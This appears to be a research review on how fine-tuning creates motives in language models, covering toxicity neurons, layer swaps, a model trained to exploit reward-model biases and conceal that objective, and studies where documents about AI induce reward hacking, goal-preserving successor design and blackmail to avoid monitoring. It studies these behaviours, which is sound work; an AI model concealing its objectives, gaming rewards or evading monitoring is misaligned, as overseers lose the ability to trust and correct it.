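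Timing can distinguish a purpose from an ability. A model that backtracks whenever its answer is likely to be wrong behaves more like something trying to be right than a model that backtracks at random, even if both backtrack in the same way. So the result supports the active-feature view of where the abilities are, but the motive, if there is one, could still lie in the connections that determine when the model uses them.

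### Toxicity features that training left in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an influential older study, seemed to offer a clear case of an upstream change. To find MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic language, the researchers selected the 128 whose output vectors were closest to a direction that detects toxicity. They then trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

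The output vectors of the toxic neurons had barely changed, but the neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues attributed the drop to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together moved the activations out of the range that activates those neurons. They concluded that training had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them. In the toy network this would be an upstream change, since "bypass" there means a new route that avoids the concept. To show that the ability remained, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the score returned to 0.458.

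Later the same year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, corrected this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to the averages measured after DPO. If lower activation of these neurons were the whole explanation, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did, but it produced only 2.5% to 24% of that reduction.

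The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, including many whose output vectors point away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues also copied the new average activations of every neuron whose shift had reduced toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. Copying could outdo the training because the researchers left out the roughly half of neurons whose shifts had increased toxicity.

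The original account was right that the change was mostly upstream of the neurons' output vectors. The original model became less toxic when it received the trained model's activations, even though its own weights were unchanged. But a small set of toxicity features does not explain the change. Restoring toxicity with seven neurons had shown what they could do when amplified tenfold, not what DPO had changed about them. The study also shows that the similarity of weights can be a misleading measure of change. Nearly every weight vector in GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, yet the toxicity score had more than halved.

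### Swapping early and late layers

Yang and colleagues put activations from a trained model into its base model. Zhou extends this to whole blocks by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other. To apply this method to a motive, a researcher cuts both models just after the layer that represents the relevant concept, swaps their later layers, and checks which hybrid behaves like the trained model.

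In the toy network, the early part contains u and v, and the late part contains w and h. The table gives the padding each hybrid produces when the base network produces none and the trained network produces 2 units. "Cue" means that the prompt mentions reward models. The last column shows how much padding remains in the trained network when c is set to zero.

| Weights that training changed | Prompt | Trained early, base late | Base early, trained late | Trained, with c at 0 |
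|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (upstream, with w already 2) | No cue | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| w (downstream) | Cue | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h (bypass) | Cue | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| v and w | No cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the base model shows the behaviour when given the trained early layers, its connections after the cut were already sufficient to produce it. If it shows the behaviour when given the trained late layers, training changed something after the cut, and ablating the concept shows whether the behaviour depends on that concept. If neither hybrid shows the behaviour, each change may depend on the other, or the two halves may be incompatible, so the researcher should check that the hybrids still write sensible text on other subjects. In a real transformer, a bypass could also begin before the cut, so the ablation is worth doing whichever hybrid shows the behaviour.

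Existing swaps have given mixed results. Zhou found that late changes worked by themselves in a mathematics model but depended largely on early changes in instruction-tuned models. The Gemma hybrids named their developer correctly only when they had the chat model's late layers.

Emergent misalignment looks different, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu produced almost as much of it with the later layers frozen. But freezing those layers restricted training to the earlier ones. Ordinary training might still produce the misalignment through the later layers, and swapping the layers of a normally trained model would show whether it does.

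Researchers can also swap one type of component between models. Hu and colleagues' hybrid, which combined the base model's MLPs with everything else from the reasoning model, wrote answers nearly as short as the base model's and showed little sign of reasoning. Its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time, so the changes to attention had some effect, but they could not produce reasoning alone, so the changes to the MLPs were necessary. It is less clear whether the MLP changes were sufficient, because the successful version with adapters also used the reasoning model's attention. Testing that would require the reverse hybrid, with the trained MLPs and the base model's attention.

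## A model trained to please reward models

Most of the models in those comparisons had learned a skill or a simple response. The RM-sycophant model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, comes closer to having an objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was already a working chatbot. They taught it a concept before they trained it to act on that concept.

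### Knowing about the biases without exploiting them

The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have. In their fictional world, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, answers that put a country's population in brackets after its name, and summaries in which the assistant claims to have enjoyed the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this world, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs about an Oxford study that had discovered the biases. The researchers then trained Haiku to predict these documents, much as in pretraining.

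Haiku learned the facts well. On multiple-choice questions about the fictional research, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. The researchers also measured how often each version exploited a bias when it could, for example by putting chocolate in a recipe. They divided the biases into 47 that later training would reward and five that it would not.

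| Version of the model | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. Training on the documents hardly changed these rates, so at this stage the model resembled the first of the two chatbots, which can list what reward models score highly but does not act on it. This result depended on a tag that the researchers put in front of every document. A version trained without the tag exploited the biases more.

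### Training the model to act on them

To produce demonstrations, Marks and colleagues instructed the document-trained model to get the highest possible score from a reward model and to plan its answers in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, leaving ordinary questions with answers that included chocolate and population figures. They also removed every conversation in which one of the five held-out biases could have applied. One was a preference for colour words in Spanish, so they removed all the Spanish answers. They trained the model on the remaining 74,177 conversations.

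The model then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for each trained bias it exploited and a large penalty for mentioning reward models' biases. A quarter of the prompts were designed to make it reveal its motives. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers in which it discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

By the end of training, the model exploited the held-out biases more than twice as often as it had after training on the documents, although it had never been rewarded for exploiting them. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the models showed these behaviours much less, so what the model had read about reward models affected what it learned from the rewards. The model might also have learned to add unrelated remarks in general, since several of the trained biases involve adding one to an answer, such as a film recommendation,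 but that alone would not explain the difference the documents made.

In another test, Marks and colleagues put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a reward-model bias that had appeared nowhere in training, such as a fondness for code blocks. They asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer contained an unnecessary code block. Because a model might follow any suggestion, they subtracted how often it did this when the article described the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The difference was close to zero for the original model and after training on the documents, then rose as the model learned to exploit the trained biases.

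This is much like telling a chatbot that reward models now favour proverbs. The code blocks were not among the 52 behaviours, so fixed connections from the concept of reward models to those behaviours could not have produced the result. The model therefore had at least some of the flexibility that separates a motive from a habit. But the test only adds biases, so it cannot show whether the model would stop putting chocolate in its recipes if it learned that reward models no longer favoured it.

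### A concept that is active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on the finished model, using pretraining text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature represented the fictional biases. In the transcoder's training data, it was active almost only where a document mentioned the Oxford study or its findings.

The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as dialogues between a human and an assistant. The bias feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. In the circuits they traced, the bias features received most of their input from features for AI and for the dialogue format, including the assistant's role.

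The group included five other features, which were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts. These are weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues identified them partly by the strong input they received from the main bias feature and partly by the words they promoted. Features chosen this way are likely to be active alongside the main one and to lead to biased answers.

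Marks and colleagues found the same pattern with a sparse autoencoder, so the transcoder probably did not create it. They looked at the token that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. Of the autoencoder's million features, only 83 were active on that token more than 90% of the time, and two of these were bias features. This suggests that auditors could look for motives by reading through the features that are nearly always active when the assistant writes, which would give them a short list of concepts the model may be acting on. A search for the concept of biased reward models would probably have flagged even the model that had only read the documents. The researchers thought of this method only after seeing that one of the bias features was nearly always active, so it still needs to be tested on a model whose objective the auditors do not know.

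The concept of the biases is the best candidate so far for a new feature, since the Oxford study did not exist until the researchers invented it. But the model would have learned the concept from the documents, when its behaviour had barely changed, so having the feature was not enough to give it the motive. We also cannot tell whether the concept got a new direction or reused an older one, perhaps one for biased judges, because the transcoder was applied only to the finished model. The feature's activity in every dialogue looks more like the result of a new trigger than a new feature.

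### Poems and law schools

Training never rewarded the model for adding a rhyme about the task to the end of a poem, one of the five held-out biases, but the model did it about 85% of the time. When one user asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote a line about roses and violets, then added a second verse, beginning with "And", about the pleasure of writing verses.

Lindsey and colleagues traced that "And" back through the model's features. Features for the assistant's role activated the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activated features for adding a note to a text that seems finished, and some of these promoted "And" and "now". When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%, and the probability that the model ended its answer there rose from 23% to 73%.

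In the second case, the user asked for the top law schools. After listing five, the model added unrelated civic advice in nearly all of the 50 samples. In 42% it told the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime, a held-out bias for discussions of law. In 56% it told the user to vote, a trained bias for discussions of politics. The bias features combined with features for law to activate features for phrases like "by the way", for reporting to the authorities and for encouraging people to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced the 9-1-1 advice to 6% and the voting advice to 0%.

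In both cases a working connection runs from the concept of reward models' biases to the behaviour, so neither behaviour is mainly a bypass. Supporters of the connection view can claim this as their clearest example in a language model, because the concept the model uses to understand the Oxford study also leads it to produce verses and advice that nobody requested. Supporters of the active-feature view can point out that the concept is active whenever the assistant writes, and that this may be the whole difference between this model and one that merely knows about the study.

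These circuits are weaker evidence that the motive is flexible. The same set of features leads to a rhyme after a poem and to civic advice after a list of law schools. Bennett and Ward look for this kind of variety, but the chatbot with fifty habits would show it too. The concept might only activate a stored list that pairs poems with rhymes and law with 9-1-1. The code-block test is better evidence of flexibility, but Lindsey and colleagues did not trace a circuit for a bias that the model had learned about from its prompt. Their method would probably have missed an important part of such a circuit, because it takes the attention pattern as given, and attention is the obvious way to retrieve a preference from an article.

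The size of the effects also calls for some caution. In these two experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set the bias features to minus ten times their ordinary activation, rather than to zero. In a linear network, this would have eleven times the effect of removing them. So we can't tell from the results how often the rhyme would have appeared if the features had only been switched off.

In their own steering experiments, Marks and colleagues measured how adding or subtracting a feature changed the probability of a biased answer. The bias features often had large effects, but for some biases the effect had the wrong sign, as if the features discouraged the behaviour. They did not know why. The size of the effect still helped them find the relevant features, but size alone is poor evidence that a feature promotes a behaviour.

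### Where the path to 9-1-1 could have come from

Some biases were held out of the later training. No demonstration or reward paired law with 9-1-1, so this training cannot have built that link from examples of it. The documents may have built it, because to predict a passage about reward models and legal questions, the model had to learn that words about calling 9-1-1 were likely to follow. Demonstrations and rewards could then have made all 52 links effective at once by activating the concept whenever the assistant writes. In the toy network, the documents would have raised w and the later training would have raised v.

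The later training could also have strengthened a step that many of the biases share. The bias features activate features for adding a note and for phrases like "by the way". These phrases are as useful for recommending a film, which the model practised, as for mentioning 9-1-1, which it did not. A stronger connection from the concept to these features would therefore promote both trained and held-out biases. This would be a new downstream connection, though a general one, and it would not promote held-out biases that don't involve an added remark, such as the colour words in Spanish.

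Both changes probably occurred to some extent. The new trigger is the simpler explanation for why unrelated biases rose together, but the circuits do not establish it.

### The chocolate soup

The trained bias toward chocolate works differently inside the model. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, the model answered "Chocolate" with a probability of 49%. Lindsey and colleagues found that the bias features promoted this answer only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support came from features unrelated to reward models, such as those for herbs and aromatics. These are active in recipes of all kinds, and in this model they promoted the word "chocolate" directly.

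Lindsey and colleagues infer that training strengthened the general route through the bias concept and also hardwired chocolate into the model's response to recipes. The hardwired route bypasses the concept. If we study the features for herbs instead of the bias concept, the same route is a new downstream connection, because an old representation of cooking now leads to a new word. Pretraining would not easily explain this route, since few people put chocolate in soup.

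Suppressing the bias features still changed the most likely answer to "Vegetables", even though their route was the weaker one. Both findings can hold because Lindsey and colleagues pushed the features to minus three times their ordinary activation in this case, rather than to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route adds 3 to the score for chocolate, the route through the bias features adds 1, and vegetables score 2.5. Chocolate wins by 4 to 2.5, and would still win by 3 to 2.5 with the bias features set to zero. At minus three times their ordinary activation, the features would contribute −3, so chocolate would score 0 and lose.

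The direct route is a habit in the sense of the experiments on rats. It does not depend on what the model represents about reward models, so it should persist even if the model learns that reward models now dislike chocolate, while the weaker route might not. The poems suggest the opposite prediction. If the model learned that reward models had begun to penalise rhymes about the task, those rhymes should become rarer, provided the route through the concept responds to the new information. Researchers could run this comparison without knowing the model's weights, and it would be a good test of whether the difference between the two circuits affects behaviour as it seems to imply.

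Behaviours that training rewards directly may become habits, while those it does not reward depend on the motive. This rule is a guess, because there is only one circuit for each of these behaviours. In its favour, Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation after long training, and the chocolate behaviour was the one the model had practised. The advice to vote was also a trained bias, but it disappeared when the researchers suppressed the bias features. However, the model had practised that advice in answers about politics, and here it appeared in an answer about law schools, so a direct route from politics to voting might not have been active.

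The soup example is a reason, on all three views of motivation, not to treat a model's behaviour as a single thing to explain. The connection view cannot locate the pursuit of high scores in the herb features' new connections, because those connections would serve any aim that chocolate served, or none. The active-feature view has the same problem, since the bias concept is fully active while the soup answer comes mostly from something else. A chatbot may also have a flexible motive to please reward models and still, out of habit, do some of the things they reward.

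### The missing comparison

Lindsey and colleagues write that the link from the assistant's role to the bias features "most likely" formed during fine-tuning. They do not show this, because they traced the circuits only in the finished model. The link could have formed earlier, since the fictional documents are about chatbots whose training rewarded these biases. A model that learned to predict these documents might have come to associate assistants with the biases before it saw a demonstration.

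The low rate of exploitation after training on the documents does not rule this out. The bias features could already have been active in every dialogue but connected too weakly to affect the answers. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiments, a small share of bad training data made the toxic persona feature more active but did not produce any measured misalignment.

To help settle the question, researchers could run the document-trained model on the same 100 dialogues to see whether the bias features are active, and then amplify those features to see whether the model adds a rhyme to its poems.

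| Bias features active in dialogues before the demonstrations? | Does amplifying them produce the rhyme? | What the later training changed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The trigger |
| Yes | No | The downstream connections |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | The strength of one or the other |

The last row would be the least informative because of the rescaling problem. The researchers would also need to check that the finished model's features describe the earlier model well, for example by training a transcoder on both models.

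Marks and colleagues tried stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues had used on sleeper agents. It did not help them audit the model, but they say they did not study it closely enough to be confident. So for now, the best account of this model is that the documents added a concept, and later training probably added a trigger for it, probably strengthened some general connections from it, and certainly left at least one strong route that bypasses the concept.

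### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the results, so researchers outside Anthropic can make the missing comparison. They used the same documents, without the tag, but replaced demonstrations and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt they collected several answers, scored each by how many biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They again held out five biases, and the model came to exploit these more often too. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers did not generalise this way. A last round of training taught the model not to admit to its objective.

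Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama to look for features that were strongly active at the start of the assistant's turn. In the trained model's chats, one of the top 20 was active on the words that exploited a bias, such as a population in brackets, a needless decimal point, a film recommendation or an appeal to vote. It was also active where the fictional documents mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases. In ordinary chats with the original model, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemical terms and discussions of machine learning.

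This looks like an old feature with a new trigger, but it could also be a new direction that partly overlaps with the old feature. As in OpenAI's persona study, the autoencoder contains only old features, so it would show such a direction as activity in the old one.

Even the trigger may not be new. Brackets full of figures and unnecessary decimal places look technical, and the original Llama might respond to them in the same way if given the trained model's answers. Film recommendations and appeals to vote are harder to explain this way. Running the original model on the same answers would show whether it responds as the trained model does.

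Sheshadri and colleagues report no steering or ablation, so their results also don't show that the feature causes anything. A feature that is active on the words that exploit a bias might only reflect that the model has written them. A cause of the behaviour should be active before the bracket opens. This is therefore weaker evidence about motivation than the Claude circuits, where the bias features were active before the answer began and suppressing them changed the answer.

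At each stage of training, the researchers froze everything the model had learned so far and trained a new low-rank addition to the weights, so the changes made by the documents, the preference training and the secrecy training exist as three separate files. A researcher could keep the first file, apply the second to only the early or only the late layers, and see which version adds rhymes to its poems. This would extend the layer-swapping test to a model with something like an objective.

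### Features for concealment

An independent analysis has already compared how the Llama model represents hiding its objective at each separate stage. It used 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The analysis fed the model the replies without the prompts and recorded how much more active certain features were on the concealing replies.

| Feature | Original Llama | After documents | After preference training | After secrecy training |
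|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's question | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Stock self-description as an AI | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Feature 33404 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Feature 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The praise and self-description features showed almost no difference after the model had learned to exploit the biases, but a clear difference after it had learned to keep quiet about them. This suggests that the model had to learn concealment separately, because the motive to please reward models did not automatically produce it. The Claude model's behaviour also suggests this, since it discussed the biases readily until reinforcement learning penalised it for doing so.

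As the first column shows, the original Llama already had half of the final difference for the praise feature, and a larger difference than the final model for feature 57634. Secrecy training did not create these features, and for those two, part of its effect was to restore a difference that the earlier stages had removed. Only feature 33404 showed no difference in the original Llama, and it peaked after training on the documents, before the model was trained to exploit biases or hide them.

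Every stage also read the same replies. A reply that opens by calling the question excellent tends to activate a feature for praise in any model that reads it, whether or not that model would write such a reply. The table therefore shows how the model represents evasive text, not what makes the model evasive. We can conclude at most that training changed what activates some old features. Without steering or ablation, we do not know whether those features have any role in concealment.

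The statistics are also weak in several places. Of the 65,536 features compared, 43 passed a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but feature 57634 did not. The tests treated the two replies to each prompt as independent rather than paired. All four features came from a list of those that differed in the final model, which favours features that happen to peak there. The analysis also averaged the activations over each reply before calculating the features. Each feature's threshold therefore applied to the average rather than to each word, which can hide a feature that is strongly active on only a few words.

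A second experiment tested whether the Llama model gives reward models special treatment. Researchers stated one of five new preferences, such as a preference for bullet points or historical figures, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Across 2,250 answers, the model seemed to comply 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for general readers.

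This seems to conflict with the code-block test, in which the Claude model responded more to the preferences of reward models than to those of other groups. But in the Llama prompts, the preference came immediately before the question, where any helpful chatbot might take it as a request. The checks for compliance were also very loose. An answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, and one that contained the word "might" counted as hedging. For two of the three evaluators, the total was exactly 600 out of 750, as would happen if four of the five checks always passed and the fifth always failed. The experiment didn't include prompts without a stated preference, so ordinary answers might have scored just as well.

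The null result therefore provides little evidence about whether the Llama model has a motive to please reward models in particular. A better test would give the evaluators opposite preferences, with reward models preferring long answers and readers preferring short ones. A model that follows any stated preference would have no reason to favor either, but one trying to please reward models should write long answers.

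## Does learning about a behaviour ever bring the motive with it?

The RM-sycophant model learned 52 fictional biases from documents, but its answers barely changed until later training rewarded it for exploiting them. If concepts and motives are separable, a model that reads only descriptions of a behaviour should learn the concept without changing its own conduct until something links the two. If descriptions often change conduct by themselves, either concepts and motives are harder to separate than they seem, or the model already had a link through which the new description could affect its conduct.

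Experiments have given mixed results. Training on documents about invented characters changed models' behaviour only after a second round of training, while training on some documents about AI systems changed it without one.

### Documents about invented characters

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends and rely on it instead.

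In the first stage, a language model wrote 1,000 documents about each character, in formats ranging from encyclopedia entries to excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the combined text. In the second stage, they trained the same model on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only one of the two traits. For Acaciawl, the answers named the owl as a favourite animal and never mentioned trees. The researchers then asked ten questions about the other trait, ten times each, and had another model judge the answers.

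In the two models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the second trait never appeared after training on the documents alone or after the second stage alone. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. A model trained only to profess an interest in quantum research began to say that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

Any further training might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained Qwen on similar traits that the documents had not described, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry. The second trait then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the matching trait. For Acaciawl, the documents may explain the difference, because the instructions for writing them included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Quanquer and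 Ducky had no such rule, but the difference also appeared for them.

The traits could also form a chain. Additional documents paired each character's second trait with a third. For Quanquer, they described how anyone who seeks to conquer humanity wants a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors, around the star Polaris. No document described the first and third traits together, but training on the first made the model show the third.

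The table gives the results for Qwen. Each figure is the share of answers that showed the trait in the second column.

| What the researchers did after the documents | Trait tested | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a similar trait (higher of two results) | Second | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| Trained the first trait, with the extra documents | Third | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| Requested the first trait in the prompt | Second | 56% | 47% | 45% |
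| Steered towards the first trait (best setting) | Second | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Trained the second trait | First | 100% | 97% | 0% |

The answers that discouraged friendships were written in ordinary prose, so training on them may have taught the model not to sound like a duck, which could explain the zero for Ducky.

### A connection without a trigger

Let p be how strongly the model represents itself as preferring owls, let q be the same for acacia trees, and let k be the strength of the connection between them:

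q = k × p

Suppose k and p both start at 0, and the documents raise k to 1. As long as p stays at 0 when the model answers as an assistant, q also stays at 0 and the model's behaviour does not change. Training on owls then raises p to 1, and q rises with it. Without the documents, k would still be 0, so the same training would produce owls but not acacias.

The prompting and steering results fit this account. Both raise p without changing any weights, so a path from the first trait to the second must have existed before the second stage. When Hahm and colleagues steered the original Qwen towards the first trait, the second never appeared at any layer or strength, so training on the documents must have created the path. The second trait still reached 60% to 80% when the researchers removed the overlap between the two traits' directions, so overlap alone does not explain the effect. These percentages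 are rough because each is the best of many settings, with only ten answers per setting.

Steering was the only method the researchers used to study the models' internals. They did not trace features or connections, and they left the mechanism to future work. They did not show that training in the second stage uses the path that steering revealed. One could test this by applying the second stage's changes, which are a separate low-rank addition to the weights, to the original Qwen. If the model then preferred owls but had no favourite tree, the effect would depend on what the documents had changed.

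If the account is right, it complicates the contrast between having a concept and having a motive. After training on the documents, Qwen behaved normally but already had a connection through which the first trait could produce the second. The later training needed only to activate the first trait. This link between the traits fits the connection view, but it affected behaviour only once the first trait was active, which fits the active-feature view.

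Ducky's third trait bears more directly on motive than naming a favourite tree does, because its documents supplied a reason for the behaviour. They described a companion that recommends Johnnie Walker whisky as a birthday present for classmates, expecting the gift to cause conflict between the user and the classmate. After training only to sound like a duck, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time. It might have been trying to cause conflict, or it might only have learned to pair classmates with whisky. One could test this by telling the model that a particular classmate would be delighted with whisky but offended by a book. If the model is trying to cause conflict, it should recommend the book.

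An earlier experiment found a weaker effect of the same kind. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught GPT-4o about a fictional chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained this model and an ordinary GPT-4o on examples with more and more such words. The model that had learned about Axolotl reached about 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the other needed seven. The model taught about Axolotl also began to call itself by that name, though less often in later rounds. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model either infers the description from the behaviour and then the name from the description, or stores all three so closely together that one activates the others. They did not look inside the model to see which.

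### Documents about AI systems

The best evidence that descriptions can directly change conduct comes from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

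The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to secretly preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

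| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new scenarios, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. The benefit remained after chat training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained with the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after chat training. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of this.

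It is also unclear how well these questions measure how a model would actually behave. They ask what an AI assistant would do, and the synthetic documents repeatedly answer that question. A model could choose the aligned action because it had learned a fact about AI systems, without being disposed to act that way itself.

For Anthropic's 2025 paper *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which Claude always exploits flaws in its reward when it can, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems.

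In the largest model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, or fell to 3.5% after the others. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. However, one model did not cheat more after the first set, and another did not cheat less after the second. The increases are modest for documents that described Claude as cheating at every opportunity. But the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 7.3% of its private notes, up from 0.5%, so the documents affected more than its final answers.

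Realistic chat training removed most of these effects, including the rare attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work. Another experiment suggests that a suppressed effect can return. The researchers took models that rarely reasoned about reward after chat training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating as much as honest work. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. If their written reasoning was accurate, the documents influenced which motive they acquired along with the behaviour.

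### An existing link from self-description to conduct

These results are compatible with concepts and motives being separate if models already have a link from what they learn about AI assistants to how they act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A document about how assistants behave would then change the character the model already plays. In the toy network, this corresponds to an upstream change that acts through a *w* that is already large. A document about Ducky would have no such effect until something led the model to play Ducky.

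The invented characters fit this explanation well. The instructions for the Acaciawl and Quanquer documents specified that ordinary AI assistants lack the first trait, which should have discouraged the model from applying the descriptions to itself.

There is some evidence that a model's behaviour and its descriptions of itself share internal mechanisms. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either risky or safe options, without labelling them as such. The model could then report whether it was risky or safe. When the researchers confined the training to one layer, it did little more than add the same vector to the activations, whatever the text. Training only a vector worked about as well. They propose that the base model already represents the general concept and uses it in many tasks, so adding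 a vector in that concept's direction affects both the model's choices and how it describes itself.

However, this experiment went from examples to self-description, and the documents have to work the other way, from description to behaviour. A shared representation makes that plausible, but we would need evidence that a description of the assistant activates the same direction, and that this activation changes the model's choices.

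The amount of text might also explain the difference between the studies. The documents about each invented character came to less than half a million words, while the Anthropic experiment used at least 92 million tokens and the pretraining experiment used over 5 billion. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the RM-sycophant model was trained on more than half a million documents about reward models' biases and hardly changed. A fairer comparison would train two models on documents that were identical except for the name, with one set about the model itself and the other about an unfamiliar character.

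A larger experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that models simply act out descriptions of AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used 230,000 of the synthetic documents from the pretraining study to train a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The model then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the documents about good and bad behaviour still had opposite effects, although smaller ones. On most of the broader chat tests, both kinds led to similar scores, at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, there was no significant overall difference.

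The documents about misbehaving AI were beneficial, although they should have made the model behave worse in chats if it had been acting out what it read. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that both kinds of document made questions of alignment more salient, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour from later training.

### Learning a description can change connections

The other possibility is that learning a concept also changes its downstream connections, as the RM-sycophant model's documents may have done when they linked legal questions to 9-1-1. A model learning to predict a story in which Ducky tells a child to forget her friends has to make Ducky's words more probable, and one way is to strengthen a path from Ducky to those words. Much of what a chatbot does is produce words, so a path it uses to write about a behaviour could later help it perform that behaviour.

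The steering results suggest that this happened in Qwen, although nothing activated the new path in ordinary use. The tag on the RM-sycophant model's documents may have kept a similar path inactive by helping the model distinguish the fictional documents from its own conversations.

Connections can also change in ways that are not visible in a model's stated opinions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on the reward, as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this opinion when challenged. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass by cheating. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, which they hoped the model's new opinion would prevent.

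The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Runs with the documents that learned to cheat scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. But stating in the prompt during training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour in the original Llama. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to misalignment and that the documents strengthened this link, even as they changed what the model said about reward hacking.

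The documents also affected the model's behaviour directly. Before any reinforcement learning, the model did worse on a test where it could use blackmail to prevent monitoring. According to the paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar problem with documents that linked reward hacking to misalignment, and avoided it only by reducing those documents to 1% of the training text.

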